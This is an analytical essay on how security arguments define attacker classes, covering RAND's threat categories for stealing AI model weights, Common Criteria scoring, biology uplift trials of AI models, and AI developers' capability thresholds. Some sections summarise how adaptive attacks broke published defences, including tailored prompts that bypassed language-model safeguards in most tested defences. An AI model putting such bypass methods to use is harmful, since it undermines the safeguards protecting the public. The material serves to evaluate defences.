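With 128-bit blocks, an attacker who makes 2^20 queries to E and 2^40 to P has an advantage of at most 0.06%. With 2^50 queries to P instead, the bound rises to about 63% and rules out very little. The bound is also far above what the best known attacks achieve. With 2^20 and 2^40 queries, their advantage is around 2^−28, or four in a billion. Alagic and colleagues leave this gap as an open question.

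Doubling the key length doesn't always make up for quantum computers, even when attackers have only ordinary access. Designers usually assume it does, because the standard quantum search method takes the square root of the number of steps an ordinary search needs. Köhler and colleagues cite a quantum attack on a construction called 2XOR that needs only ordinary queries and has an exponent 2.5 times smaller than that of the best non-quantum attack. If the non-quantum attack took 2^256 steps, the quantum one would take about 2^102, rather than the 2^128 expected from a square root.

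## Drawing classes by skill, money, time and access

A cryptographer can define a class as every algorithm within a stated running time and number of queries. Nobody has a comparable definition of a burglar, a hacking group or a terrorist cell, so security planners describe these attackers by their numbers, knowledge, budget, time and existing access. They must also decide where to divide each scale into classes. These decisions are matters of judgement, so anyone relying on the argument needs to know how much it depends on them.

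### RAND's five categories

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sorts attempts to steal an AI model's weights into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the definitions unchanged.

| Category | People | Time | Budget, up to | What they start with |
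|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure and no access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access, or an employee's access |
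| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from a range of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The category names are only examples, and the figures take precedence over them. Each category covers operations up to roughly the stated level. A skilled hacker who works alone for six months on a budget of $5,000 exceeds the OC2 limit for time but is under its other limits. The only category that fits is OC3, which also includes ten-person gangs with a million dollars. This is cautious, because a defence that stops the gang should also stop the lone hacker, but it makes the hacker look much more capable than they are. RAND accepts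 this distortion to have a single scale, and describes the categories as thresholds along a continuum.

The budget covers spending on one operation and leaves out what the attacker has already built, so two attackers with the same budget can have very different capabilities. RAND warns against judging an attack by its full price, such as $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. A state that already owns such a tool pays far less to use it again.

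### From expert scores to security levels

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or techniques an adversary can use to advance towards its goal, and consulted 32 experts in interviews and workshops. For each technique and each category of attacker, the experts estimated how likely a single operation was to succeed, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). To count as a success, the technique only had to bring the attacker closer to the weights. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary security. If a technique targeted a particular defence, they assumed that defence was in place. They also considered whether the weakness would exist, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

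The published scores are a rough centre of expert opinion rather than strict averages, because most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND disregarded claims that an attack was infeasible for a category when there was evidence that such attackers had carried it out. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least reliable for the strongest attackers. Many state operations never become public, and RAND expects its assessments to err towards underestimating the threat.

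The scores help to set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category. A measure against a technique belongs in the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for it. If a technique scores 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 across the five categories, for example, the countermeasure first appears in SL3. Eight of the 38 techniques scored 1 for the first three categories and higher for OC4 or OC5, so defences against them are needed only at the top two levels. RAND adjusted the resulting lists of measures over several rounds with the experts, partly so that a system would still have some protection if one measure failed.

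This procedure identifies the attacks a level has to deal with, but it does not show that the level's measures stop them. The experts scored attacks on a company with ordinary security, and nobody rescored them with the SL3 or SL4 measures in place. Whether the measures are sufficient is a separate expert judgement. The definitions of the higher levels are also worded more weakly. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, an SL4 system can likely thwart most standard state operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. Stopping most operations is weaker than ruling out a class. Each score also covers a single operation, not the total risk from many attempts.

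### Attacks that are open to everyone

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same categories to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are harder to guard than weights because an employee can give away an important idea in a short conversation, while a leading model's weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers. Twenty experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, contributed to a list of 44 ways to obtain such insights. Six are new, including reading a screen over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of staff.

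The experts judged several techniques feasible for every category, including OC1. These include using exposed passwords or keys, exploiting misconfigured systems, tricking employees, and learning secrets from former employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's human and process failures, so the attacker needs little technical skill. They cite the 2024 report's figure that 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes uploaded to GitHub contain unprotected secrets.

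The boundaries between the categories make no difference against attacks like these. Someone who finds a working password in public code does not need $10,000, or even $1,000. A company that has neglected such basics cannot rule out OC1, however advanced its other defences are. Tampering with hardware before it reaches the company, by contrast, takes physical access, a relationship with a manufacturer or a sustained operation, which the experts thought beyond most OC1 and OC2 attackers. A capability boundary is therefore useful only against attacks whose difficulty depends on that capability.

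### Where insiders belong

RAND calls its categories monotonic, meaning nested, but OC3 contains two very different attackers. One is a gang of ten with skill, money and tools but no access to the company, and the other is a disgruntled researcher with access but much less of everything else. RAND groups them because a robust defence costs about the same against either. The two defences only partly overlap, and SL3 includes the measures for both.

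The categories are still nested, since OC3 contains everything in OC2 and more. But OC3 has no strongest member, so one test cannot cover the whole class. To rule out OC3, a tester would have to attack once as the gang, once as the researcher, and once as a gang that has bribed the researcher. RAND's scoring doesn't require the third test, even though bribery is a listed technique, because it rates each technique separately, based on the OC3 attacker who is best at it.

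Any company with employees has potential insiders from the start, but the order of the categories also suggests that a company needs to worry about its own staff only after it has dealt with professional hackers. RAND acknowledges that SL2 leaves insiders out and that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A designer can avoid the problem by treating access as a separate dimension, so that "OC1 resources with an employee's login" becomes a separate class.

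### Adding up points

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, also puts attacks on a single scale, but does so by adding up points. An evaluator scores each possible attack on the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, equipment, and window of opportunity it requires. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) describes the window of opportunity as the period during which an attacker has access to the product. According to *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems*, an attack scoring 0 to 9 points requires Basic attack potential, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more beyond High.

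Suppose an evaluator finds an attack on an electronic lock. It takes a proficient attacker with ordinary equipment, some restricted information about the design, and easy access to the lock. The evaluator first estimates that it would take up to a month, and later revises this to two months. The scheme's general scoring table gives these points:

| Requirement | Up to one month | Up to two months |
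|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 7 |
| Expertise: proficient | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product: restricted | 3 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity: easy | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment: standard | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **11 (Enhanced-Basic)** | **14 (Moderate)** |

If the lock only has to resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, it fails on the first estimate, but on the second estimate this attack is no longer a reason to fail it. The estimate alone makes this difference, since the lock and its potential attackers are the same. A gap of less than a month between estimates could have the same effect, because the table scores time in steps. An attack that takes five weeks gets the same seven points as one that takes two months.

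Adding points also assumes that one resource can make up for another. In the same table, needing the most closely guarded information about the product adds 11 points. An attack that requires this information but is otherwise easy enough for anyone to carry out in a day with ordinary tools therefore scores 11, which puts it in the same band as the one-month attack on the lock. But an employee who has the information and no technical skill can carry out only the one-day attack, while a proficient outsider can carry out only the one-month attack. Like OC3, the band contains attackers who cannot do what others in it can.

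The scheme partly makes up for this by producing a written score for each attack. A reader who doubts the two-month estimate can change that number and see how the total changes, which is much harder to do with a verdict that a product resists "sophisticated attackers".

### What AI developers say about their adversaries

AI developers often use phrases of that kind. For a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) examined the safety policies that twelve developers had in place on 21 April 2026. Zhang collected every description of the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

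Magic, which builds AI for programming, gave one of the most specific descriptions of an attacker: a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million to spend on computing. Other policies refer to "well-resourced" or "low-skilled" actors without defining either term. The policies from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area.

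Even policies that give examples define skill levels differently. Microsoft's policy gives someone with a STEM education as an example of a medium-skilled actor, while Anthropic's uses an undergraduate STEM degree to illustrate a basic technical background. If both companies announced that they had ruled out attackers with basic skills, they would therefore be making different claims.

Vague classes also make a result hard to use when a developer cannot rule something out. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A government would have to decide which programmes are moderately resourced before it could act on this.

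Reusing a class defined by the cost of defence for another purpose can lead to mistakes, as in Google DeepMind's policy, which refers to RAND's categories. According to the policy, the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons have low to medium resources, and are therefore unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat of stealing the model. That is plausible for outsiders. But OC3 also includes disgruntled employees, whom RAND put there despite their limited resources, and having little money is no evidence that someone isn't an insider.

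### Six attributes instead of one scale

Zhang proposes that developers describe each adversary by six attributes and state a tier for every one of them.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in the field | 5 |
| Prior knowledge of the harmful domain | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | 5 |
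| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 5 |
| Infrastructure | Whatever the public can get | Large, lasting facilities | 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 5 |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 5 |

This format can describe attackers that do not fit on a single scale of capability. One of Zhang's examples is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or infrastructure but deep knowledge of the subject and plenty of time. A disgruntled systems administrator would be a lone actor with little money, but their privileged access would put them in the second tier for infrastructure. A blank row in the table also shows that the developer has not considered that attribute.

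The six attributes allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 combinations, too many for any developer to test. But the tiers within each attribute are roughly cumulative, so one result can cover many profiles. If a developer rules out an attacker at the third tier of every attribute, it also rules out everyone at or below that tier on all six, which is 3⁶ = 729 profiles, or about 6% of the total. The other 94%, including the extremist cell, exceed the tested attacker in at least one attribute. These percentages don't measure risk, since some profiles are far more common than others. A developer can choose a few demanding profiles that together cover the attackers it considers plausible, and then explain why it left out the rest.

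Zhang's boundaries for organisation and infrastructure are easier to defend than those for money and time. Each step up in organisation adds a feature, starting with leadership, followed by specialised roles, central command and the ability to retain knowledge when people leave. Specialised roles, for example, let a group do things it otherwise could not. The infrastructure boundaries similarly mark when an attacker gains access to restricted resources, then owns its own, then operates at large scale. The boundaries for money and time divide continuous scales. An attacker with $51,000 is in a higher tier than one with $49,000, even though the two can do almost exactly the same things. The top tier for money also groups an $11 million operation with RAND's billion-dollar ones.

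Zhang's proposal would reveal disagreements but not settle them, because two developers could still choose different profiles and defend their choices. Zhang also points out that major developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, have mostly published no descriptions of their adversaries, even though they cannot withdraw a model after releasing it. Zhang cites DeepSeek and MiniMax as examples.

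### The same capability in a different position

An attacker's position relative to the system can matter as much as its resources. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use, such as filtering their output, limiting how many requests an account can make, and cryptographically signing the instructions a model sends to other software. Ansari rated each against adversaries at three levels of capability in four roles: the developer who trained the model, the deployer who runs it, the user who sends it requests, and the fine-tuner who retrains it for new purposes. The table shows how many mechanisms Ansari rated adequate against users and deployers.

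| Adversary's role | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Deployer | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Against the most capable deployers, such as states, three mechanisms are partly effective and seventeen are inadequate. Most of the twenty depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model. A state that runs a model on its own computers can switch off the filters and stop keeping records, while a user with the same resources still has to go through someone else's system. Neither role nor capability alone is enough to predict how well the mechanisms work. Nine are adequate against a weak deployer and only three against a strong user, even though the deployer has the more powerful position.

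The figures rest largely on one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five, but checked only the ratings of how ready each mechanism is for use, not the ratings against adversaries. In most cases, Ansari also generously rated the strongest version of a mechanism that any major vendor offers, because a regulator could require that version.

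Nested classes can help to catch errors in the ratings. If a medium-capability attacker can do everything a low-capability one can, a defence can't work better against the medium-capability attacker. Yet Ansari rates one mechanism, secure hardware that certifies which model is running, adequate against medium-capability fine-tuners and only partly effective against low-capability ones. Either the two classes are not nested or at least one rating is wrong. Anyone with a similar table can check for this inconsistency by comparing the ratings in each row, without running new tests.

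### Boundaries set by what defenders can afford

RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because of what it costs to stop them. Defenders also use cost to decide where the list of adversaries should end. The higher levels of protection are expensive. For the most sensitive AI research, the top level listed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes a ban on remote work, restrictions on travel, and living quarters on site. Their experts agreed that strong attackers require strong security and that it would be costly, but they disagreed strongly about whether the secrets were worth the disruption.

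The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced a similar question when it strengthened the design basis threat for nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001. Its threat assessment staff first recommended changes based on what terrorists had shown they could do, then altered some of the recommendations after the nuclear industry objected to including certain weapons. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the NRC for creating the appearance that it had based changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, instead of on the threat itself. NRC officials replied that the changes resulted from further analysis of intelligence.

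The two explanations could lead to the same list of weapons, but they support different conclusions. If intelligence suggests that no likely attacker has a certain weapon, leaving it out is a claim about the world that new intelligence could refute. If the plant's operator can't afford to defend against the weapon, attackers who have it may well exist. The operator can then claim only to have met its own responsibility, and the public is safe from those attackers only if someone else, such as the police or the army, can stop them. If a safety argument doesn't include the reason for leaving an adversary off the list, readers can't tell which explanation applies.

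In May 2025, shortly before it first applied a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3 to one of its models, Anthropic revised its policy so that the security part of the standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Stating such an exclusion openly lets readers take it into account, but the conclusion must include it too. A company in this position can argue that its weights are safe from certain outsiders and less capable insiders, but not that they are safe from theft in general, particularly when RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

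### Moving the boundary

A developer can test whether an arbitrary boundary matters by moving it and checking whether the conclusion changes. Suppose the developer claims to have ruled out attackers with budgets up to $10,000, and the cheapest successful attack it knows of costs $12,000. If the ceiling were $15,000, the claim would be false. The claim holds by a margin of only $2,000, and nobody can estimate attackers' budgets that precisely. If the cheapest known attack instead costs $400,000, the conclusion is the same with a ceiling of $10,000, $50,000 or $200,000, so the arbitrary choice does no harm.

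In both cases, the cost of the cheapest known attack is more informative than the name of the class. A reader who expects richer attackers can compare that cost with their own estimate of attackers' budgets and see how far it would have to fall before the claim failed. The figure is only as good as the search behind it, since there may be a cheaper attack that nobody has found.

The less certain designers are about a quantity, the further they should move its boundary. RAND's budget ceilings rise by a factor of 10 or 100 at each step, so tripling a ceiling is a modest change. For time, the Common Criteria example suggests trying at least the next step in the table. Designers should test the rules for interpreting scores in the same way. RAND's rule first requires a defence against the technique that scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 at SL3. If the rule used scores above 2 instead of above 1, it would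 not require that defence until SL4. If many defences move to a different level when the rule changes, the levels depend heavily on the cut-off.

Access rarely comes in small increments, so the equivalent check is to give the attacker one more thing, such as an employee's password, a copy of the design documents or an hour alone in the server room. A single addition can matter a great deal. For example, an attacker who gets just one decryption query can break the ElGamal cipher.

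When moving the boundary slightly changes the conclusion, the designer can gather evidence to rule out the stronger class as well, or justify the boundary with a reason that does not depend on the result, such as that most real attackers fall well below it and few are near it. Otherwise the conclusion has to state the boundary, as in "no attacker with less than $10,000 and no inside help". The same applies to trials that measure what novices can do with an AI model's help. If volunteers with one more year of biology would have succeeded, the result depends on how the researchers defined a novice.

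## Testing whether a class of attackers can succeed

Nobody can prove a limit on what a determined amateur can do with a search engine and an AI model. In cases like this, the defender has people attempt the harm, or a harmless task that resembles it, and counts how many succeed.

The result depends on choices the tester makes beforehand. Real burglars aren't available for the test, so the tester has to choose someone to stand in for them and decide what tools, time limit and incentive to provide. A locksmith paid by the hour may give up sooner than a thief who expects €10,000, but may do better than any thief after seeing the door's drawings. The tester must also define success, because a hole big enough for an arm may be enough to steal watches but not televisions.

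Zhang, whose six attributes for describing attackers appeared above, recommends setting these assumptions before the test, as medical researchers register their analysis plans before a trial. Otherwise, a developer that sees two of thirty volunteers succeed could decide afterward that those two knew too much to count as novices.

### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

If one tester with a crowbar gets through the stockroom door, some thieves with crowbars can too, unless the tester had something that class of thieves lacks, such as a key. If the tester fails, the door may be strong enough, but the tester may also have been clumsy, chosen the wrong method or stopped too soon.

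Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the door has a weak spot, and that a tester would have a 30% chance of finding it if it existed. If the tester succeeds, the probability of a weak spot rises to 100%, but if the tester fails, it falls only to 0.35 / 0.85, or about 41%. If the tester had a 90% chance of finding the spot, a failure would lower the probability to 9%. If five independent testers each had a 30% chance and all failed, it would fall to 14%. But five testers who had learned from the same manual might all miss the same spot, in which case their failures would lower the probability little more than one failure would.

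The strength of the evidence from a tester's failure depends on how often the tester would have succeeded if success were possible. The test doesn't measure that rate, but the owner can estimate it by planting known weaknesses in practice doors and counting how many the tester finds.

### What a run of failures can establish

If each attempt succeeds with probability q, then n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this falls to 5%:

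(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded from 2.996. After 150 straight failures, the bound is about 2%. A higher success rate is still possible, but it would produce 150 straight failures less than one time in twenty. One success in the 150 attempts would raise the bound to about 3.1%.

These bounds are looser than a safety argument usually needs. Getting a bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts in a row. Getting it down to one in a million, which would keep the total risk from a thousand independent attackers under 0.1%, takes about three million.

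The attempts also have to be independent. Ten people who each fail fifteen times produce 150 failures, but if success depends only on who is trying, the effective sample size is ten, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of such people who could succeed is about 26%.

Even with independent attempts, the bound applies only to the average success rate of people like the volunteers, while the exclusion premise concerns every member of the class. If one person in a hundred always succeeded and the others never did, a random sample of 150 would include none of the successful people 22% of the time. The tester would then report a bound of 2%, even though some members of the class always succeed. Recruiting the most capable people the class definition allows tests the premise better, but the results no longer estimate the average.

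### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift is the amount an AI model adds to what a person can do. Researchers measure it by randomly assigning people to two groups, giving one the model and the other only ordinary tools, and comparing their success rates.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI models before learning which group they were in.

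The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted a series of tasks modelled on a procedure that has legitimate and harmful uses. The instructions gave only the goals, and participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

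Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The difference is not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with the models having no effect, but also with the models cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

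To show that the models make no important difference, the developer would have to decide in advance how large an effect matters, then show that the whole interval lies below it. This trial would not have ruled out a doubling, because 2 is inside the interval, but it would have ruled out a tripling.

The interval is wide because only nine people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubled completion rate, assuming the models made no difference.

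Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps at all. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, the completion rate was higher in the AI group than in the group without AI. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less weight than the planned one, but given these figures, the trial is not good evidence that the models were useless.

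A small uplift would not rule out the class, because the exclusion premise limits how often attackers succeed, not how much a model helps them. Four of the 77 people in the trial completed the work, which puts the 95% upper bound on the completion rate at about 11.5%. A developer could cite the trial to argue that its model adds little to the danger, but not that novices are incapable of the work.

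Completing the tasks is also different from causing harm. The participants had an easier job than an attacker would in some ways, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine them into one project. But the job was also harder in some ways, since participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help, or continue after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst case.

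The researchers also changed the definition of success during the work. On the second day, they added an easier standard for moving on from the first task because few people were passing it. After the trial, but before learning who was in which group, they relaxed the criteria for another task. Both changes had practical reasons, and the blinding protected the comparison between the groups. It did not protect the absolute completion rate, which depends directly on how strict the criteria are.

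### The same class at a different task

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. Over two months, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions relevant to biosecurity, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47, with scientific backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computer-based tasks, usually one each.

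| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Work | Hands-on laboratory tasks | Questions and computer-based tasks |
| Time | Up to 156 hours in all | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Result without AI models | 6.6% completed the core tasks | About 5% accuracy |
| Result with AI models | 5.2% completed the core tasks | Over 17% accuracy |
| Effect (95% interval) | Completion rate × 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds of a correct answer × 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

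Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but the interval they give is for an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

The gap between the two studies is unlikely to be due to chance. If the models had multiplied the odds of completing the laboratory tasks by 4.16, about 23% of the AI group, or 17 or 18 people, would have finished, but only four did.

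Both results can be true of novices because the studies measured different abilities. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices can work out a correct plan unaided and 80 can with a model's help, but only six, all among the original 20, have the manual skill to carry it out. The model quadruples the number of novices with a correct plan, but six succeed either way. The laboratory trial provides some evidence of such a bottleneck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach manual technique better than text does. They also suggest that novices may not notice when a model's advice is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and the people using them requested the right ones no more often than the other group did.

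Which study matters more therefore depends on what the attacker lacks. The laboratory result is more relevant to a novice working alone. The larger effect on knowledge may be more relevant to a novice whose partner has practical skills but lacks the specialist knowledge.

Both studies probably understate what a skilled user could get from the same models. On one test, models working alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance, was mostly left to the novices. Motivation may also have been low, since most of the people answering written questions were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this as a reason to trust that nobody cheated, but it also makes these participants poor substitutes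 for a committed attacker. The models date from mid-2025 and are far weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so neither study sets an upper limit on what current models can add.

### Attackers who study the defence

Research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures, shows that a test can be very misleading when the tester does not look for the best attack. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Attackers usually find these changes by computing the gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel so that the classifier's error grows fastest.

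Defensive distillation, an early defence, reduced the success rate of attacks known at the time from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then designed new attacks that succeeded every time. Running the old attacks on a million pictures would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have measured more precisely how well those attacks worked.

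*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Seven relied on disrupting the gradient. Some applied a step such as rounding to the image, which leaves no useful gradient, and others added randomness. The classifiers were still vulnerable, but the standard attack could no longer compute how to change the pixels. The researchers replaced the rounding step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, and averaged over many random runs. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

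In adaptive testing, the tester studies a defence and designs an attack for it. Designers began testing their own defences this way, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences that their designers had tried to test adaptively. Designers are badly placed to find the remaining weaknesses in their own defences, because they have usually fixed the ones they can think of.

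The same thing has happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences against prompts that get round a model's safeguards or hijack it. Attacks tailored to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

Adversarial training, which trains a classifier on pictures that have already been attacked, survived the 2018 review, but the classifier still mislabelled about half of the attacked pictures. Other researchers returned to proving that a defence works. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) had a classifier label many noisy copies of a picture and take the most common answer. They proved that no change below a certain size can alter that answer,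 apart from a small chance of sampling error. On a standard collection of photographs, the method gave 49% of pictures a correct label that was guaranteed against small changes. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture.

The 3/n rule requires care about what n counts. If a team runs an attack on 10,000 prompts without a single success, the bound for that attack is 0.03%. But if the team designed only four attacks, it has tried only four times to do what an adaptive attacker does, and four failures give a bound of about 53%. Even that bound assumes the four designs were independent and as good as the attacker's. In a stronger test, several independent teams receive full details of the defence and can revise their attacks after each failure, and the reported result is the best that any team achieves.

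### How Anthropic rules out state programmes and expert teams

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is a task that any model with the dangerous capability should be able to do. A model that fails lacks the capability, assuming that the task really is necessary for it and that the testers got the model's best performance. A model that passes may still lack the capability, but the test can't rule it out. A rule-in test is harder, and passing it is evidence that the model has crossed the capability threshold.

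The threshold for Opus 4.6 was the ability to give substantial help to "moderately-resourced state programs" developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the model did not reach it. The model scored too high on the automated biology tests for them to rule out much, so Anthropic relied mainly on uplift trials and on experts who probed the model. In one trial, people with the model performed about twice as well as people without it, but the experts did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, people with the model made significantly fewer critical errors, but not so few that Anthropic would have stopped treating the trial as grounds for a rule-out.

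Anthropic described the result as "less clear for Opus 4.6 than we would like". Anthropic had a limited understanding of the attackers and the capabilities they would need, partly because access to information was restricted. Zhang's account of these doubts is fair but leaves out Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed the threshold.

Choosing a stand-in is particularly difficult for this class because a company cannot recruit a state weapons programme for a trial. It can recruit experts for a limited time, but their trials cannot settle whether a programme with its own laboratories, more staff and several years would get much further with the same help. The company must argue separately that it would not.

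Anthropic has since updated its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Its decisions now use two levels, CB-1 for known types of weapon and CB-2 for novel ones. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, describes CB-2 in terms of a well-resourced team that could use the model to replace extremely specialised expertise. Such a team is a different class of attacker from a moderately resourced state programme, so the February and September decisions do not use the same threshold.

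Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, partly because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model. This reasoning depends on the earlier decision about Mythos 5.1 being sound. According to the *Review*, that decision was based mostly on Mythos 5.1 failing to provide good strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated advice when people worked with it. More skilled users might have got better results from Mythos 5.1.

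Anthropic again decided that its model fell short of CB-2 when it released Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Teams wrote reports with the model's help, and none scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 participants in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model.

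Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have reversed it. A result can rule something out only if a different result would not have. Anthropic could have announced beforehand, for example, that a single report scoring 6 for feasibility would count against the model. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give warning of a sudden jump in capability. If each model is a modest improvement on one that passed, the testers may keep accepting small steps until somebody finds a way round the remaining weaknesses.

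Anthropic does not rely on these tests alone. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both names refer to the same underlying model. The public gets Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections related to both thresholds for the earlier Mythos 5, although it had judged that the model reached only the first. The article proposes warning levels between the thresholds, set in advance and triggered by partial evidence. A developer would then have to act on growing doubt, without first deciding that a model had crossed a threshold.

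### Krueger's objection

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Krueger does not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future.

Tests cannot show that no attacker could possibly succeed, but they can support the narrower claim that attackers of a certain kind succeed with at most a certain probability. After 150 failures and no successes, a 10% success rate among people like the volunteers tested is no longer credible. Testers can also give volunteers advantages that real attackers would lack, such as better tools or full details of the defence. If these volunteers still cannot complete a necessary and easier part of the attack, that is good evidence that weaker attackers cannot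 complete the whole attack.

This reply works well for the shop door and reasonably well for novices with a particular AI model. It becomes weaker as the model improves, because easier tasks stop being useful once the model can do them. Anthropic's automated tests had largely reached that point by February 2026. That leaves a judgement about whether a state programme would also fail where experts fail.

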